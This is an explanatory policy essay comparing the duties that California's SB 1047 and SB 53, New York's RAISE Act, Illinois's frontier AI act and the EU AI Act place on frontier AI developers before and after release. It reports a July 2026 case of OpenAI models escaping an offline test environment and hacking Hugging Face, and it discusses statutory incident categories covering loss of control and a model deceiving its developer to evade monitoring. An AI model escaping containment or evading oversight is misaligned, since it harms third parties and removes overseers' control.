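# Why frontier AI laws emphasize pre-release documentation over post-deployment duties

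## Which duties can come before and after a model's release

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and the European Union's AI Act covers the same kind of model. The three state laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Their heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

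These laws mostly require documents, many of which are due when a model is released. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine statutes, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four measures that all nine share: a written safety framework, publication of that framework, an assessment of the model's dangers, and steps to reduce them. Requirements for the months and years in which people use the model seem less extensive. Explaining why legislators wrote the laws this way, and judging whether they should have, both depend on distinguishing the duties that come before release from those that come after. The distinction is hard to draw because release is only one event in a model's life and not always the most dangerous one.

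### From training to withdrawal

Engineers train a large model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. During training, the developer can inspect and change everything, but outsiders see almost nothing. A cloud company that rents out the chips can tell that an enormous job is running, but not what the model is learning. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, would have imposed duties on these computing providers too.

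Once the model works well enough, employees start using it, often to write software or run experiments. This internal use may last for months, or indefinitely if the company never offers the model to anyone else. The developer can record every request, switch the model off at any moment, and keep its existence secret.

Testing overlaps with internal use. Staff test whether the model could, for example, help someone build a weapon, and whether its safeguards withstand determined attempts to bypass them. Outside evaluators may also get temporary access and can recommend changes, though only the developer can make them. According to CSIS, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release.

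Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment.

A model can do harm outside the company before its release, and a duty that starts at release comes too late to prevent that. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment, connected to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI does not deny the attack, which it has called a "warning shot". California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring,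 and it is suing under a general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices.

Release lets people outside the developer, including customers, researchers, competitors and criminals, see how the model behaves in their own use of it. A developer can also release a model in stages. For example, Anthropic began with a restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, so most outsiders did not have access at first.

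After release, the developer keeps changing the model. It may retrain parts of it, connect it to new tools, or tighten the filters that screen requests. A big enough change restarts the release duties, because the state laws treat a "substantially modified" version like a new model. The developer has a good deal of say in which changes are big enough, since SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it decides this.

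Finally, the developer withdraws the model, usually because a newer one has replaced it. If the weights never left the developer's servers, turning off access ends public use of the model. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do little more than stop distributing them.

### Hosted and open-weight models

What a developer can see and do after release therefore depends on where the weights are. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer or a partner runs. Users' requests to those servers usually pass through automatic filters, and the developer can log the requests, notice patterns of abuse, close accounts, or swap in a repaired version overnight. But privacy promises restrict how much the developer reads, it may see less on a partner's servers than on its own, and a careful attacker can split a suspicious job into many innocent-looking requests.

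An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run on their own machine, and retrain, including to remove the safeguards. The developer cannot see this happen or fix copies that people have already downloaded, but it can publish a better version and hope that people switch.

SB 53's definition of deployment covers both hosted and open-weight models, since "use" fits the former and "copying" and "modification" fit the latter. But hosted models are much easier to control after release. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and a second model, Fable. Such an order can work only if the models run on servers where access can be blocked.

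A thief who copies a hosted model's weights effectively has an open-weight model that only the thief controls. This helps explain why the state laws require safety frameworks to cover the security of unreleased weights, even though they contain few rules on how a developer should run a model day to day.

### Documents, tests and approval before release

Legislators can require documentation, testing or approval before a model is released. These requirements place very different demands on a company, though people often call them all "safety checks".

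Documentation duties require a developer to write something down and, usually, to publish it. One example is the transparency report that the state laws require when a developer releases a frontier model. It works much like the ingredients list that a food company prints before sale, which informs shoppers and inspectors but does not keep bad food off the shelf. Under the reporting duty alone, a developer could publish an alarming test result and release the model the same day. The developer's own safety framework might prevent that release, since SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

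Mandatory testing requires someone to examine the product itself. In the United States, for example, a toy maker must have an accredited laboratory test a children's toy before selling it. Testing rules vary in who runs the test and whether there is a pass mark. A rule without a pass mark requires an AI developer to find out how dangerous its model is but lets it decide how to respond.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a third-party auditor to report on whether the developer has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. An auditor could do this thoroughly without testing the model, although CSIS discusses the requirement under the heading of model evaluations.

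Under an approval system, a regulator decides whether a developer can release a product. An airline, for example, cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the aviation authority has certified the design. Similar rules have been proposed or considered for frontier AI a few times. In 2023 OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models. In 2026, after reports that Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, the White House considered an order under which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe", as its economic adviser Kevin Hassett put it. CSIS reports that the order issued in June instead set up a voluntary scheme in which participating companies give the government early access to their models. This lets the government test those models but does not make their release depend on its approval.

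### Monitoring, reporting, reassessment and correction

A continuing duty lasts as long as people use the product. The most basic is monitoring, or collecting evidence of how the product behaves in ordinary use. A water company samples its tap water whether or not anyone has complained, and the developer of a hosted model can similarly check its logs. But the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on what users, researchers and journalists choose to publish.

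Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about a defined harmful event. For example, a pram maker must tell the consumer-safety regulator if it learns that one of its prams has folded up on a child. The deadline usually runs from the moment the company knows. In New York, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the 72-hour period will start when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that doesn't monitor for incidents may never learn of one, so the period may never start. Reporting duties therefore depend on monitoring, but a law can impose them without requiring developers to monitor.

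Reassessment means checking whether the original judgement about risk still holds. A model can need this even if nothing has gone wrong and its weights haven't changed, because users find new ways of prompting it, other companies connect it to new tools, and evaluators get better at drawing out abilities that the first tests missed. A developer that releases a model's weights can still reassess it, because it keeps a copy that it can test again at any time.

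Correction is the duty to act on problems that the other duties reveal. A carmaker that discovers a faulty airbag recalls the cars and replaces the part. For a hosted model, correction could mean a new filter, a retrained version, narrower access or withdrawal. For an open-weight model, it can mean a warning and a new version, but the developer can't make anyone install it. SB 1047 contained a strong version of the duty, a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

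### Why "documentation" and "pre-release" are different things

It would be convenient if documents belonged before release and actions after it. They do not line up that way.

Many documents are due on a schedule unrelated to release. SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and, by default, to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months. Illinois will require a yearly audit report, which the developer must keep while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. SB 53's quarterly summaries may concern a model that is never released to the public, so neither "pre-release" nor "post-release" describes them accurately.

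A rule that applies before release can be a plain prohibition. The National Law Review reports that, from 1 January 2027, the Illinois act prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its fees. These conditions are easy to meet, because the statement gives only the company's identity, places of business, certain owners and regulatory contacts, and no information about whether the model is safe. The ban continues after release because it also covers operating a model. Governments can also impose new prohibitions after release, as the June directive on Mythos and Fable showed.

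The developer may publish even the transparency report, the clearest case of a pre-release document, "before, or concurrently with" release. If the report comes out at the same time as the model, nobody has time to object before release.

The complaint that frontier AI laws produce too much paperwork and too little action needs separate evidence from the complaint that they concentrate on the moment of release and neglect what follows. Incident reports are paperwork filed after release, so a law with strict incident reporting would partly answer the second complaint but remain open to the first.

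### Status of the laws in December 2026

No federal statute currently overrides the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts to override them by executive order, policy framework and proposed agency statement. The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would in its current form bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is rewriting it to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one.

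- California SB 1047: vetoed. Governor Gavin Newsom rejected it in September 2024.
- EU AI Act: in force. The EU enacted it in June 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.
- California SB 53: in force. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes.
- New York RAISE Act: not yet in force. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, date its enactment to 19 December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as reported in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).
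- Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act: not yet in force. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of the framework and audit duties at 1 January 2028.

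## What the laws require at each stage

Each duty on frontier developers applies before or during training, at release, at intervals while the company is active, or after something has gone wrong. The table sorts the main duties by these four stages. The EU AI Act has two rows because it sets separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The two sets of rules differ most in what they require after release.

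| Law | Before or during training | Before or at release | At intervals or continuously | After an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol; cybersecurity; ability to shut down fully | Risk assessment; safeguards; no release or ordinary use at unreasonable risk | Yearly review, outside audit and signed compliance statement | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 53 | Safety framework | Transparency report | Yearly framework review; summaries of internal-use assessments, by default every three months | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if life is at imminent risk) |
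| RAISE Act | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement | As SB 53 | As SB 53; disclosure statement renewed at least every two years | As SB 53, but within 72 hours |
| Illinois act | As RAISE, with the framework due from 2028 | As SB 53 | As SB 53; disclosure statement renewed at least yearly; outside audit every year from 2028 | As RAISE |
| EU AI Act: models | Notice to the European Commission that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk threshold | Technical documentation; summary of training content; evaluation of systemic-risk models | Up-to-date documentation; for systemic-risk models, risk assessment, mitigation and security | For systemic-risk models, report serious incidents without undue delay |
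| EU AI Act: high-risk systems (not yet applicable) | Quality and governance rules for training, validation and testing data | Check of conformity with the Act; monitoring plan | Active monitoring throughout the system's lifetime | Report within 15 days at most; investigate; correct |

Every row has an entry under "at intervals or continuously", so all of these laws impose duties that continue after release. But in the three enacted state laws, the recurring duties concern the company's paperwork: reviewing a framework, summarizing assessments, renewing a registration and, in Illinois, hiring an auditor to check compliance. None of the three requires a developer to examine how people use a released model.

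The safety framework is in the training column because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or has started to. A large company therefore needs a framework once training is under way, even if it never releases anything.

### SB 1047: conditions on training, use and release

LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, from the one introduced in February 2024 to the enrolled text of 3 September. Only the enrolled text went to the governor. That text covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, and some expensively fine-tuned versions of them. It had no revenue test.

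The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and implement a written safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to identify a testing procedure and explain how the tests dealt with later changes to the model, such as someone removing its safeguards. Its requirements had to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. The developer would also have had to make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and show the attorney general the full one on request.

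"Full shutdown" meant halting training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. The bill required the developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown and left it to the developer to describe in the protocol when it would do so. The developer also had to implement the protocol as written, so those conditions would have bound it. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction.

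The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, set further duties that a developer had to meet before releasing a model or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", a term that covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.

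The bill then would have prohibited both release and ordinary use if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer would have judged that risk itself, without needing approval before release, and the attorney general could have sued if the judgement looked careless. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered, among other things, the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models.

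The prohibition may also have continued after release. It covered using a model or making it available, and a company makes a hosted model available for as long as it keeps the model online. A developer that released a model in March and learned in June that it posed an unreasonable risk would arguably have had to withdraw it. No court has ruled on that reading because the bill never became law.

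Other duties would have continued after release. Each year, the developer would have had to re-evaluate its safeguards and procedures and hire an independent auditor to check its compliance. While the model remained in commercial or public use, a senior executive would also have had to sign a yearly statement to the attorney general assessing what critical harms the model might cause and how far the protocol, even if followed, might fail to prevent them.

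The bill required incident reports within 72 hours. An event counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if no one was hurt. Such events included theft of the model's weights, a critical failure of a technical control, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

For violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

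### SB 53: the framework and the release report

SB 53 kept the written protocol, under a new name, and dropped most of the conduct that SB 1047 would have required around it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics:

1. Using national, international and industry standards.
2. Setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them.
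3. Applying mitigations in response to those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.
5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations.
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report.
7. Securing unreleased weights.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
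9. Governing the company so that staff carry out these processes.
10. Managing risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight.

Topics 2 to 5 describe a process leading to a decision to release a model or use it widely. Topics 7 and 10 cover models that are still inside the company. Only the topic of critical safety incidents deals directly with problems in the outside world, and it also covers incidents before release. A developer can write about monitoring under several of these topics, but none requires it to do so.

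SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for developers' approaches. A developer can comply whether its thresholds for catastrophic risk are high or low, as long as it describes them and acts on them. SB 1047 would have required protections adequate to meet a duty of reasonable care.

The transparency report is due no later than release. Smaller frontier developers need to include only basic information: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under the framework. They can put this information in a system card, the technical document that the main AI companies already publish with a new model.

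SB 53 does not require a developer to update the report while the model stays the same. If researchers find a way of prompting the model after release that draws out a dangerous ability the developer's tests missed, the developer does not have to retest the model or publish a correction unless its own framework commits it to do so. The law always prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it is unclear from the text whether leaving an outdated report online would count as making one.

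The act's most regular duty requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This duty is weaker than it first appears because developers can specify another reasonable schedule and the provision does not explicitly require a new assessment each quarter. The summaries are also confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough they are.

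### How narrow a "critical safety incident" is

Incident reporting is SB 53's main provision for what happens after release. In the findings at the head of the act, the California Legislature stated that incident reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence". How much they enable depends on what companies have to report. Four kinds of event count:

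- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorization, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

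Under the statute, a "catastrophic risk" must meet two conditions. First, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Second, the model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a comparison of the two laws by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists the scale of harm and the kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough.

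The definition leaves out many events that most people would consider serious. If criminals direct a model step by step in an attack that shuts down a port and costs $3 billion, the damage is large enough, but the attack probably falls outside the definition because humans were in charge. SB 1047 would have covered a model that provided "precise instructions" for such an attack on critical infrastructure. If a spy agency steals a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft itself, although a warning would be most useful at that point. A model that persuades one vulnerable user to harm himself is also unlikely to qualify, unless a developer or a court describes the event as a loss of control.

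Deception of the developer is the only one of the four that can be reportable before anyone is harmed. A company is unlikely to notice such deception unless it is already watching its models closely.

SB 53 defines critical safety incidents slightly more broadly in its whistleblower protections than in its reporting rules. The protections cover employees whose job involves managing the risk of these incidents, and they count a theft of model weights that leads to property damage, even without injury. So an employee may be protected partly because she works on preventing a kind of incident that her employer would not have to report.

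When an incident qualifies, the developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office must review the report and may pass it to other parts of government. From 2027, it must also publish anonymized totals each year. SB 53 does not require the developer to correct the problem, and it gives the Office no power to order a correction.

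### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

SB 53 can still make monitoring compulsory for a particular company. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to screen all requests to its hosted models for attempts to make pathogens and to review the results every week. If it later stops, it has broken the law. If it also claims to be continuing, it has broken the separate rule against false statements about compliance. A competitor whose framework never mentions screening can skip it without breaking either rule.

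How much the attorney general can enforce depends on how companies write their frameworks. A promise to "monitor for misuse as appropriate" leaves little to enforce. A developer can also change its framework without anyone's consent or advance notice, though it must publish a materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. A company could therefore drop a weekly review it had promised and tell the public up to a month later.

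The arrangement also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep promises vague, because specific commitments create legal risk. However, a developer has to justify material changes publicly, and customers, journalists and legislators may notice if it removes a safeguard. The arrangement is better than an unenforceable pledge, but the company still chooses which continuing duties it has.

### What New York and Illinois changed

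The RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments that Governor Hochul negotiated removed this ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and added the transparency report. The amended act therefore requires more pre-release documentation than the earlier version but has less power to prevent a release.

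Most of RAISE's final text follows SB 53 word for word. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amendments, differs in a few relevant places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics. The 72-hour period for incident reports can start from a reasonable belief, whereas California's 15 days run from discovery. A developer needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. RAISE has no whistleblower protections.

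New York's most important addition may be the power of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information". The office will administer the act, and the state has not yet used this power. The office could, for example, require a developer to report what it did to fix a problem and whether the fix worked. The clause covers information, so it would not clearly let the office require the fix itself.

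Illinois kept the 72-hour deadline and the New York penalties, and added an annual audit. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says Illinois is the first state to mandate independent third-party audits of this kind. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

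The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires an audit of compliance with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. This is narrower than Morrison Foerster's description, "safety audits of frontier AI models". The auditor must explain any material deviations from those requirements. It is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that it read them on the premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

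An audit of paperwork can still affect what happens after release. If a company promises weekly reviews of suspicious traffic in its framework, the auditor has to check that they took place, because the act requires compliance with the framework. Auditors in Illinois will look for lapses every year, whereas California's attorney general would need to learn of one from a whistleblower, a leak or an investigation. The audit adds no monitoring duties beyond those in the framework, so a company with a thin framework will have an easier audit.

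The Illinois act delays its framework requirement until 2028 but does not delay its requirement for transparency reports, even though those reports must summarize assessments made under the framework. This should matter little in practice during 2027, since California already requires large developers to have a framework.

### The EU: different duties for models and for high-risk systems

The EU's rules for general-purpose models also start with documents. Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop a model and put it on the EU market under their own name. They must document how they trained and tested the model, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. They must also keep the technical documentation up to date, while the US states do not require this for transparency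 reports.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also keep the model secure, and track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Finally, it must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, placing on the market or use. The provider can hardly finish this work on release day, because the risks from use change as people find new uses. But Article 55 does not specify what evidence the provider must collect, or how often.

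Providers of models that were already on the market when these duties took effect in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. It can fine providers and, under Article 93, request that they reduce a serious risk or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the three state laws gives a regulator a comparable power over a released model.

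Articles 72 and 73 go much further, but they govern high-risk systems. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 73 requires them to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. A single death can count as a serious incident, whereas the catastrophic-risk definition in the state laws requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

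These duties will often fall on a company other than the frontier developer. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model and sells it under its own name, the firm must monitor the tool under Article 72. OpenAI has duties for the model under Articles 53 and 55, but it would have the Article 72 duty only if it were the provider of a high-risk system.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's most detailed requirements on monitoring after release therefore do not yet bind anyone.

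For frontier models, much of the missing detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Its safety and security chapter commits them to post-market monitoring of systemic-risk models. Suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, watching public forums for signs of misuse, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. They also agree to give independent evaluators access to their models for this monitoring. They must update a model's risk report if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, and in most cases at least every six months for their most capable models. A first incident report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as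 the theft of weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harms. The company then sends follow-up reports until it has resolved the incident. A provider that does not sign must still comply with Article 55, but it can propose other ways of doing so.

### How far the premise holds

The three enacted state laws require little attention to a model once people are using it, and in that sense the premise holds. A developer can comply with SB 53 without reading a log, retesting a released model or fixing a known fault, as long as it hasn't promised any of these in its framework and no critical safety incident occurs. RAISE has the same gap, though New York's new office could narrow it by regulation. Illinois adds a yearly check on whether companies keep their promises, but lets them decide what to promise.

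The claim that frontier AI laws emphasize pre-release documentation is overstated if it means that the laws' duties end at release, or that the laws are strict before it. The requirements for frameworks, internal-use summaries and incident reports all apply to a company that has not released a model for years. None of the three laws makes a release depend on a test result, except through the developer's own framework. SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirements for both before and after release, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the shutdown capability, the yearly compliance statement and the audit. Legislators replaced rules about conduct with rules about disclosure at every stage, rather than moving duties from after release to before it. The transparency report is the most visible result of that change.

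The EU is a partial exception. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers have a continuing legal responsibility for the risks from their models' use, and the Commission can act against a model that is already on the market. However, the specific commitments to monitor frontier models come from a voluntary code, and the Act's own detailed monitoring rules cover other products and have not yet taken effect.

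## The case for preventing severe harm before release

The state laws target catastrophes involving weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape control. One defence of their emphasis on release is that developers should find out, before outsiders can use a model, whether it could contribute to such a catastrophe. This is an argument about what the law should require, so it could be right even if legislators had other reasons for writing the laws as they did.

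### Why acting after release may be too late

Safety rules for ordinary products rely partly on learning from accidents. If a kettle has a faulty switch, a few people burn themselves, and the maker traces the fault and recalls the kettle before more people are hurt. This works because the first accidents are small and the maker can prevent later ones. With AI, the first accident could be a catastrophe, and the developer may not be able to prevent later ones.

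Some of the harms are irreversible. Nobody can bring back the victims of an engineered pathogen, and the pathogen may keep spreading long after the developer has closed the account of the person who made it. Loss of control is also irreversible, because the developer would need control of the model to correct it. Property damage fits the argument less well, because the owners of a port can rebuild it even after a cyberattack does $1 billion of damage.

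A single event may also cause severe harm. The first ten burns from a kettle can show that it is dangerous, but the first successful attack with a pathogen could already be a catastrophe. Reporting that attack to the state within 72 hours might help prevent a second one, but it would be too late to prevent the first.

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it loses its main way to correct problems. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, give the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta let researchers apply for the weights, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of its terms. If testers had then discovered that LLaMA could help someone build a weapon, Meta could not have retrieved the copies.

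Finally, the threat of having to pay compensation may not make developers careful enough, because the damage may be greater than everything they own.

These points make a strong case for acting before harm occurs, but a weaker one for acting before release, because the harm may come long after release. The developer of a hosted model can still close accounts or withdraw the model between its release and the first attack. For an open-weight model, however, release is the last point at which the developer controls every copy.

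Holding back one company's model may also only delay the harm. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one or two years. A defender of early action can reply that even a year would be useful, because hospitals or power companies could use it to fix flaws in their systems. Security researchers already keep a newly found software flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it.

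### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

The point about compensation comes from a longer debate in law and economics. Under a liability system, people who suffer harm can sue, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. Under safety regulation, an authority sets a standard and checks whether companies meet it. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) identifies four conditions that help determine which system works better. The conditions are general, so they can be applied to AI.

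Liability has an advantage when companies understand their own risks better than the authority does, because it leaves each company to choose its precautions. Frontier developers know far more about their models than a state agency does, so this condition favours liability. It also gives some support to SB 53, which requires a developer to write its own safety framework. This leaves the choice of precautions with the company, while still applying before any harm occurs.

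The case for regulation is stronger when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a company worth $5 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million. It has little financial reason to spend $200 million on removing the risk, even though society would gain from that. How strongly this favours regulation depends on the developer. Google could pay a $1 billion judgment, but a start-up that has just passed the laws' $500 million revenue threshold might not be able to, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

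The case for regulation is also stronger if victims can't establish who harmed them, because they can't sue successfully and companies then have less reason to be careful. An attacker might use models from three developers, or an open-weight model that strangers have retrained and renamed, and investigators might never work out whose work made the attack possible.

Liability can cost less to enforce than regulation because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm, whereas regulators also have to check companies that will never hurt anyone. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) illustrates the difference with restaurant sprinklers. If checking a sprinkler system costs $500, a regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. If courts check only after a fire, and a restaurant with sprinklers has a 1 percent chance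 of one, the expected cost is $5 per restaurant. That saving matters when there are thousands of restaurants, but much less when there are only a handful of frontier developers and the possible damage is in the billions.

Overall, the conditions favour regulating the most severe risks from frontier AI. That fits Shavell's conclusion that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. Liability would still have a role. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) found that neither system is always better and that using both is generally an advantage.

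But regulation in Shavell's sense can also apply after release. In the 2012 paper he describes it as checking compliance "before, or independently of" harm, and one of his examples is the speed limit, which police enforce while people are driving. He also notes that an inspector would want to know whether sprinklers still work, and might return every year. A duty to examine a hosted model's logs each week would be the same kind of regulation. Shavell's comparison therefore supports rules that apply before anyone gets hurt, whether they apply before release or continue after it.

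### What Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* was an early and detailed attempt to say what rules for these models should contain. Its contributors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics, though a note on the first page warns that they did not all endorse every claim. They described three problems:

- A model may have dangerous capabilities that its developer did not expect and has not detected.
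- Even when the developer knows about a capability, it may be unable to stop people from misusing it.
- The capability can spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation.

For the future models that worried them most, they discussed licences, which would let a government refuse permission for a wide release and possibly for training. They compared this with the rules for medicines and experimental aircraft. They thought licensing would be justified only for the highest-risk activities, and that requiring it for the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They suggested first identifying models to regulate by the amount of computing power used in training, and mentioned 10²⁶ operations. The three state laws use the same number.

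They also proposed four safety standards. Developers would assess a model's dangerous capabilities and how controllable it was, bring in outside experts, let the assessed risk determine whether and how they released the model, and monitor it after release, responding to new information about it. A developer that could not reduce severe risks with enough confidence would not release the model.

Under that last standard, developers would keep track of new ways to make models more capable. They would repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before large updates. They would also set up channels for incident reports and tighten safeguards promptly if a model turned out to be riskier than they had thought. Finally, they would keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice, for instance by not publishing its weights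 until doing so appeared sufficiently safe.

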